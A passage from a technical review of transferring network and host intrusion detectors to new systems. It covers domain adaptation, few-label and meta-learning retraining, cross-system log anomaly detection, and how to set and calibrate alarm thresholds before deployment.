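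Alignment is also inherently limited when the two networks have different shares of attacks. If *F* made the networks exactly alike, *C* would flag the same fraction of records on both. Suppose *C* is perfect on the source, where 4% of flows are attacks, and 12% of the target's flows are attacks. It would flag 4% of the target and catch at most a third of the attacks. With the shares reversed, it would flag 12% of the target, and at least two-thirds of its alarms would be false. F1 could not exceed 0.5 in either case. The DANN's F1 of 0.619 is above this limit, so the alignment was probably partial. Layeghy and colleagues also blame class imbalance, since most adaptation methods assume balanced classes.

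The problem is worse on a live network than in that test, because the target's unlabelled records may contain no attacks. Training would then pull some of the target's normal activity toward the source's attacks.

One way around this is to align groups of similar records instead of all records at once. Wang (2026) did this in *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* for control traffic from a gas pipeline and a water storage system, whose records have different numbers of features.

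1. Compress each system's features separately with PCA, to the same number of dimensions.
2. Sort each system's records into clusters, each represented by one actual record.
3. Match every target cluster to the source cluster whose representative is nearest.
4. Learn a projection that brings matched records together while keeping the source's attacks and normal records apart, and train a classifier on the result.

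Wang reports accuracy up to 49% higher than five baselines, with the clustering step adding up to 26% on some tasks. These are maximums, so typical gains are smaller. The first step is also questionable. PCA finds the directions in which one dataset varies most, so the first dimension might reflect pressure readings in the pipeline and message timing in the water system. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, and flipping one could change which clusters match. Step 3 also matches every target cluster to a source cluster, even when the source had no such activity.

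### Using a few labels

Labelled records from the target system can correct a detector directly. Hakim and colleagues tried this with the four small models they had trained on Edge-IIoTset. They set aside half of their Gotham sample for testing and gave each model 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the labelled records in the other half.

The decision tree's F1 stayed near 0.170 until it had 25% of the records (14,805), then rose to 0.638. The LSTM reached 0.585 with 2,961 records but fell to 0.429 with 14,805. The feed-forward network rose only from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network never improved.

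Hakim and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the architecture, but they acknowledge that they updated the models differently. They refitted the tree from scratch on all its original data plus the new records. They trained the neural networks on the new records alone, for five more passes at a tenth of the original learning rate.

These choices may explain much of the pattern. The original data come to about 210,000 records, so 5,900 new ones are under 3% of what the tree sees, which may be too few to change its main splits. Giving the new records more weight might have helped sooner. The neural networks may instead have been limited by how little their weights could change. Adam, their training method, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. If the batch size stayed the same, 14,805 records gave about 290 steps, so hardly any weight could move by more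 than about 0.03. The LSTM's results could still jump, because its inputs are 16 yes-or-no values. Many records are therefore identical, and a tiny change can push a whole group of them across the alarm threshold in either direction.

The experiment did not include a tree trained only on the 14,805 Gotham records, so we can't tell whether the source data helped. If the sample was split in half at random, the test half also contains near-copies of the labelled records, which would inflate the scores of every model trained on them. Labelling 14,805 records would also be a lot of work for an analyst, although only about 1,500 of them would be attacks.

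Meta-learning tries to make do with far fewer by practising adaptation during training. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-UAD*, used a version with two nested updates. For each practice task, the model gets a few labelled flows from one type of attack and takes a training step:

θ′ = θ − α ∘ ∇*L*(θ; support flows)

θ are the starting weights, and α gives each weight its own step size. The outer update then changes θ and α so that the adapted weights, θ′, do well on *other* flows from the same task. After many tasks, θ should be a starting point from which a few examples are enough.

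Feng and colleagues trained Meta-UAD on 30 malware families from a collection of Android malware traffic and tested it on the remaining 12. With 5, 10 and 20 labelled flows from a new family, it had F1 scores of 0.949, 0.966 and 0.981, compared with 0.681, 0.763 and 0.815 for a random forest. Without the final adaptation step, the meta-trained model scored 0.893 to 0.943, so adapting to the labelled flows added 0.04 to 0.06 and most of the advantage over the random forest came from the earlier training. All of these families come from the same dataset, so the results show adaptation to new malware rather than to a new network. Feng and colleagues also trained on the malware collection and tested on CIC-IDS2017, then did the reverse, with 20 labelled flows. They report that Meta-UAD again did best.

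Some results described as transfer depend on far more labels. *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), which studies networks of military devices, pretrains a model on TON_IoT and reports 71.6% accuracy on UNSW-NB15. Before that test, it retrains the relevant models on 110,794 labelled UNSW-NB15 flows, so the score mainly measures how well they detect attack types left out of the retraining.

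Labels matter most when the target's attacks have changed. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.0 on distributed denial-of-service attacks for a model trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on the 2018 recording without adaptation. It attributes this to a new variant that floods servers with UDP packets instead of web requests. That cannot be the only reason, because the model also missed the web floods in the 2018 recording. The paper's method labels selected target records and adds generated records to the training data.

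### Moving between text logs

The most direct comparisons of these options use text logs, the messages that programs write as they run. Most of the research is on detecting failures, such as a lost disk, rather than intrusions, so the scores show how well the methods transfer to new systems but not how many attacks they would catch.

Two systems can describe the same event in different words. *LogAction* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two supercomputers, BGL and Thunderbird, whose messages both report a missing file but share little of their format. Recent methods therefore strip the changing parts, such as file names and numbers, from each message and pass the remaining template through a language model. The model turns templates with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, which serve as a common schema without anyone having to write one by hand.

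*LogTransfer* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to move a detector between systems this way, by sharing part of a neural network between source and target. Duan and colleagues say this method works only when the two systems are of a similar kind, such as two programs from the Hadoop family. *MetaLog: Generalizable Cross-System Anomaly Detection from Logs with Meta-Learning* added meta-learning and reports an F1 above 0.8 with 1% of the target's logs labelled.

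*From Few-Label to Zero-Label* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) then removed the need for target labels. Its method, FreeLog, combines meta-learning with a domain classifier like the one in a DANN. The paper compares FreeLog with earlier methods on logs from BGL, HDFS (a distributed file system) and OpenStack (software for running a cloud). The table gives F1.

| Method | What it had from the target | HDFS → BGL | BGL → HDFS | OpenStack → HDFS | OpenStack → BGL |
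|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogRobust | Nothing | 0.552 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.430 |
| NeuralLog | Nothing | 0.544 | 0.421 | 0.062 | 0.250 |
| DeepLog (no source data) | Normal logs | 0.562 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.562 |
| FreeLog | Unlabelled logs | 0.860 | 0.806 | 0.802 | 0.776 |
| LogTransfer | Some labels | 0.756 | 0.604 | 0.676 | 0.699 |
| MetaLog | Some labels | 0.929 | 0.815 | 0.759 | 0.824 |
| LogRobust (no source data) | Some labels | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.824 |

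Detectors that used no data from the target system mostly failed. About 3% of HDFS sessions are anomalous, so flagging every session would give an F1 of about 0.06. LogRobust scored lower than that in both transfers to HDFS.

FreeLog gained a lot from its unlabelled logs, beating DeepLog, which learned only the target's normal logs, by 0.21 to 0.39. This is the best evidence here for adapting without labels, but Zhao and colleagues report no run with the domain classifier or the meta-learning alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

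The last row is a baseline for the rows with labels. LogRobust, trained only on labeled data from the target, beat LogTransfer in all four columns and matched MetaLog whenever the source was OpenStack. MetaLog's source data helped only between HDFS and BGL, by 0.105 in one direction and 0.047 in the other. A poorly chosen source can therefore add nothing, and LogTransfer's results suggest that it can do harm.

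For HDFS, "some labels" meant labels for 1% of the anomalous sessions and 10% of the normal ones. By the session counts that Chagna and Goldschmidt list, that is about 170 anomalous sessions and 55,000 known or assumed to be normal.

LogAction trains a model on the source, then has an analyst label only the target records that look least like the source data or that the model places near the boundary between normal and anomalous. With 2% of the target's logs labelled, it had a mean F1 of 0.930 over six transfers between three datasets. On a target with 100,000 log sequences, someone would still have to read 2,000 of them.

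A team with a few labels from the target system can run the comparison in the last row of the table. It trains one detector on the source data alone, one on the target's labels alone and one on both, then tests all three on later target records that were not used in training. If the target-only detector does as well as the one trained on both, the source data are not helping, and the team's effort is better spent on labelling more target records.

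## Setting the alarm threshold on the new system

A detector can still rank attacks above normal activity on the target system and fail because its alarm threshold was set on the source system. Resetting the threshold takes much less work than retraining on target records, because the model stays unchanged and the developer needs only its scores from ordinary days. Resetting helps only if the ranking still holds on the target, as it did for XGBoost between the two CIC recordings. The single decision tree's ranking did not hold, so no threshold could have made it work.

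### How a threshold fails while the ranking survives

Suppose a detector scores five normal processes on the source system between 1 and 4, and three attack processes between 7 and 9. The developer sets the threshold at 5. The logger records more events per process on target A, which doubles every score, and fewer on target B, which halves every score.

| System | Normal scores | Attack scores | False alarms at 5 | Attacks caught at 5 | Thresholds that would work |
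|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 4 to 7 |
| Target A | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 | 14, 16, 18 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 8 to 14 |
| Target B | 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2 | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 2 to 3.5 |

The AUROC is 1 on all three systems, but no single threshold works on any two of them.

Even on one network, an alarm threshold can stop working within a week. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* trained boosted trees on Monday to Thursday of CIC-IDS2017, froze the model and replayed Friday's 703,000 flows in order. The AUROC was 0.86, but the model caught only 8% of the attacks, both at the usual threshold of 0.5 and at the threshold that maximised recall minus false-positive rate on the training data. Friday's attacks were mostly of types that were scarce earlier in the week, and most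 of them scored below both thresholds. During a flood in which attacks made up 46% to 99% of the flows, recall never exceeded 0.5%, while the AUROC over the same periods was between 0.68 and 0.96. The false-positive rate was close to zero, so there was room to lower the threshold, but the paper does not report how many false alarms that would have caused.

*Diff-DDoS* (2026) reports an extreme case from attacks on 5G networks. One detector ranked every sample of a text-message flood above every normal sample, yet its F1 was 4.8% at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.05, chosen on separate validation data, raised the F1 to 99.6% with no false alarms. For a silent-call attack, the same adjustment left the F1 at 48.5%, with large differences between training runs, because the detector did not rank every attack sample above every normal one.

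Choosing a threshold by F1 requires labelled attacks, which an organisation rarely has for a new system. Most practical rules therefore set the threshold from normal records alone.

### The highest normal score

The usual rule for anomaly detectors is to set the threshold at the highest score among the validation records, which are normal records kept out of training. Guerra and colleagues used this rule for every learned detector they compared. It produces no false alarms on the validation records, but its false alarm rate on later records depends on how many validation records there were.

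The calculation assumes that validation and test scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent records from an unchanging system are exchangeable. Records from before and after a software update usually are not. If *N* validation scores and one new normal score are exchangeable and none are tied, each of the *N* + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new record therefore exceeds the threshold with probability

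1 / (*N* + 1)

and *M* normal test records should produce about *M*/(*N* + 1) false alarms.

| Normal validation records | Expected false alarms among 200,000 normal test records |
|---|---|
| 500 | 399 |
| 10,000 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 2 |

These rates follow from how much validation data happened to be available, not from a deliberate choice. The number of false alarms also varies a lot, because every false alarm depends on the same single score. With 500 validation records, the median is about 280 false alarms, but one time in twenty the count is above 1,200.

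Moon and colleagues measured the effect on the CADETS host of E3. With the threshold set on all 111,331 validation nodes, one trained model raised 2 false alarms among 281,585 test nodes. They then reset the threshold using 500 validation nodes drawn at random, and repeated this 100 times without changing the model or its test scores. The median was 464 false alarms, and the middle half of the draws gave between 203 and 869. The formula predicts averages of 2.5 and 562, so it describes this host fairly well.

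A threshold set on validation records fails when those records lack some kind of normal activity. On ClearScope, another E3 host, the validation period contained only 70 network nodes. A different model raised 10,340 false alarms there, and 8,496 of them were network nodes that had not appeared in training. Collecting more validation records from similarly quiet days would not have helped much.

The length of the test period also matters because these detectors give each node the highest score among its events. A program that runs all week has seven times as many chances to score high as it had on a one-day validation set.

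Using the highest validation score as the threshold can also set it too high, since one odd normal record or an unnoticed attack is enough to raise it. At this threshold, the detector Magic caught no attack process on any of the four E3 hosts that Guerra and colleagues tested, although its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.997. In a test by Moon and colleagues, the same rule set the threshold too low. They compared two thresholds on identical scores from one trained copy of Kairos, which flags stretches of time. The highest validation score, 5.04, caught all four attack periods with 38 false alarms. A fixed threshold of 100, which the PIDSMaker software uses for Kairos, caught the same four with one false alarm.

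### Thresholds that look better afterwards

Guerra and colleagues raised Theseus's F1 on THEIA from 0.251 to 0.623 by multiplying its alarm threshold by 0.6. The published rates imply that Theseus then caught roughly 40 of the 67 attack processes instead of about 10, and that false alarms over the two test days rose from about 10 to a little over 20.

The researchers found the factor of 0.6 on the test days, so nobody could have known to use it beforehand. No factor helped much on CADETS or FiveDirections. Still, the gain on THEIA shows that Theseus ranked the attacks there better than its original threshold suggested.

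A fairer test on the same data would be to choose the factor using the attacks in the validation periods, then apply it once to the test days. The result would show how much of the gain an operator could expect.

The problem also occurs with network data. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) list nine recurring weaknesses in how researchers evaluate such detectors, including thresholds that depend on the random seed or the test period.

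### Choosing the false-positive rate

A developer can choose a target false-alarm rate and set the threshold at the matching quantile of the validation scores, rather than at the highest score. If the threshold is the *k*-th highest of *N* validation scores, a new normal record exceeds it with probability *k*/(*N* + 1). With 10,000 validation records and a target of one in a thousand, *k* is 10. A larger *k* also makes the rate steadier. The actual rate typically differs from the target by about 1/√*k*, which is 30% for the tenth-highest score and 100% for the highest. A reasonable minimum is therefore enough validation records to make *k* equal to 10, or a million records for a target rate of one in 100,000.

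Conformal calibration expresses the same idea as a p-value for each new record:

p = (1 + number of validation scores at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most α, the false-positive rate the organisation will tolerate. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), this keeps the probability of a false alarm within α for almost any scoring model, provided the assumptions hold, the main one being exchangeability. With only 500 validation records, the smallest p the formula can give is 0.002, so a detector with α set to 0.001 never raises an alarm.

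The guaranteed false alarm rate is an average over all normal records. If database servers produce 1% of these records, 5% of those could raise alarms while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. Calibrating each group of similar machines separately avoids this, but each group then needs enough normal records of its own.

Scores from the source and the target are not exchangeable, so the calibration records have to come from the target. They need no attack labels, but someone has to check that no attack was under way. Calibration cannot repair a poor ranking. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) tested a method that gives each flow a set of possible labels, meant to include the true label at a chosen rate. When the traffic changed, recalibrating on traffic altered in the same way restored that rate. On HIKARI-2021 the sets usually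 shrank to about one label. On RT-IoT2022 and CIC-IDS-2018 the model often ranked the true label low, so the sets had to be larger, and therefore less useful, to include it.

### From a rate to alarms a day

The number of false alarms staff must handle depends on how many decisions the detector makes as well as on its false-alarm rate. A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, as *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) calculates for industrial plants. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) considers a detector that judges 340 flows a second. It raised about 7,400 false alarms an hour when the rate was limited to 1%, and 313 when the limit was 0.1%. Even the stricter limit produces about 7,500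 a day if every flagged flow is a separate alarm. By comparison, *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation's load at roughly 100 alerts a day from all its tools together, though it warns that reported volumes vary enormously.

It is therefore sensible to choose the threshold from a tolerable number of alarms, but a threshold fitted to that number on past days may not produce it on later ones. Moon and colleagues tried this on CADETS in E5 with a vote among ten copies of Velox. They fitted thresholds so that the vote raised at most 5, 10 or 20 alarms a day on normal validation data, counting repeated alarms on one node within 24 hours as one. They then added a hard cap that discarded further alarms once that many had been sent in the past 24 hours. The test period contained two attack campaigns.

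| Target and cap, alarms a day | Actual alarms a day, no cap | Campaigns found, no cap | Alarms a day with cap | Campaigns found with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.4 | 1 of 2 | 4.2 | 0 of 2 |
| 10 | 43.2 | 2 of 2 | 9.0 | 2 of 2 |
| 20 | 57.6 | 2 of 2 | 16.8 | 2 of 2 |

Without the cap, the detectors raised three to eight times as many alarms as planned. The cap enforced the limit but could discard correct alarms, because it accepted alarms in order of arrival. On THEIA in E5, earlier false alarms filled a cap of ten, which then discarded both correct alarms, while a cap of twenty kept them. An attacker who can trigger harmless alarms could fill the cap on purpose.

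Staff could instead review the highest-scoring records at the end of each day. This works even if every score on the new system doubles, because the ranking stays the same. But it delays the response by up to a day, produces a full list even on days without an attack, and misses attacks that don't rank near the top. On CADETS in E3, nodes were ranked over the whole test period. For 39 of the 40 copies of Orthrus, the list needed an average of 283 nodes to include at least one from every campaign. For the remaining copy, it needed 38,067.

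### When normal activity keeps changing

Every rule above depends on future normal activity resembling the calibration records. Xiao and colleagues trained detectors on a single day of activity from the computer whose normal activity changed daily, then tested them on the following week. The false-positive rate was below 12% for Kairos and below 1% for Orthrus, but above 23% for the other three detectors. Orthrus achieves low rates by flagging very little, and it caught only one of 44 attack nodes on the Windows sandbox.

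The three causes of false alarms that they found there call for different responses:

- **Rare activity** had already appeared in training, but seldom. A longer calibration period should help, because its high scores then count toward the quantile.
- **Unknown activity** has no counterpart in the calibration records, so no quantile can allow for it. A developer can only leave a margin or add the new activity later.
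- **Renamed activity** means familiar programs with new file names, parameters or addresses. Replacing the changing parts with placeholders before scoring deals with it better than a higher threshold, which would also hide attacks.

Recalibrating regularly keeps the threshold close to current activity. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) uses a weighted quantile, which gives some calibration scores more weight than others, and derives a bound on false alarms that does not require exchangeability. The weights can favour recent scores, but this reduces the effective amount of data. If the weight of a record halves every week, even a year of records is equivalent to only about 20 days of equally weighted ones, which may be too few for a very low false alarm rate. If an intruder stays for weeks, their activity also enters the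 calibration data and raises the threshold.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* recommends recalibrating when the data have visibly drifted rather than at fixed intervals. For cloud monitoring data, *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) found that thresholds fitted on training data can keep working under stable conditions, but that their stability needs to be checked explicitly.

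### Grouping similar alarms

Xiao and colleagues also reduced false alarms after detection, without changing the threshold. They described each process by the files, processes and addresses it used, giving more weight to objects that few other processes used. They then used a clustering algorithm to group processes with similar behaviour, and dismissed every group with more than 20 members as harmless. Nodlink's false-positive rate fell from about 25% to about 10%. There were about a third as many groups as false alarms, so an analyst who checked one process from each group would save about two-thirds of the work.

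The test could not show whether attacks were still caught, because the computer had not been attacked. In the paper's data from the cryptocurrency-mining attack, the 27,329 attack nodes that Nodlink flagged came from only 112 distinct objects. At least nine in ten of the nodes must therefore belong to objects that appeared more than 20 times. If repeated runs of the same malware behave alike, the rule would put these nodes in large groups and dismiss most of the attack.

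Showing each group of alarms as one alarm with a count saves most of the work that automatic dismissal would save, without discarding anything. Automatic dismissal is safer for groups that also appeared during a calibration period that someone has checked for attacks.

### A trial before the alarms go live

The trial below needs about three weeks of records from the target and one person who can investigate alarms.

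1. Decide how many alarms a day staff can investigate, and divide by the number of decisions the detector makes a day. Twenty alarms from two million flows is a rate of one in 100,000.
2. Run the detector silently for a week, with the model frozen, and save every score. Confirm that it can score events as they arrive. In the replay by Zhao and Hassan, none of the 18 combinations of detector and dataset could do so.
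3. Run existing rules over that week and investigate the highest-scoring records. Remove confirmed attacks only. Deleting harmless records because they scored high would set the threshold too low.
4. Set the threshold from the remaining scores with the quantile rule. In this example a week holds 14 million flows, so the threshold is roughly the 140th-highest score.
5. Apply the threshold unchanged to a second week, still without alerting staff, and compare the number of alarms with the planned 140. If there are several times as many, sort a sample into rare, unknown and renamed activity, correct what can be corrected, and repeat steps 4 and 5 on new days.
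6. In a third week, stage a few safe attacks, including a quiet one that uses only programs already installed. Record whether each raises an alarm, how long that takes, and how many normal records score higher. If thousands do, the ranking has failed on this system, and the detector needs target records for retraining.
7. Fix the threshold and the rule for grouping alarms in writing, then switch the alarms on. Track the daily count of distinct programs that raise them. When it drifts, check for an attack before recalibrating, and run the old and new thresholds side by side for a few days before dropping the old one.
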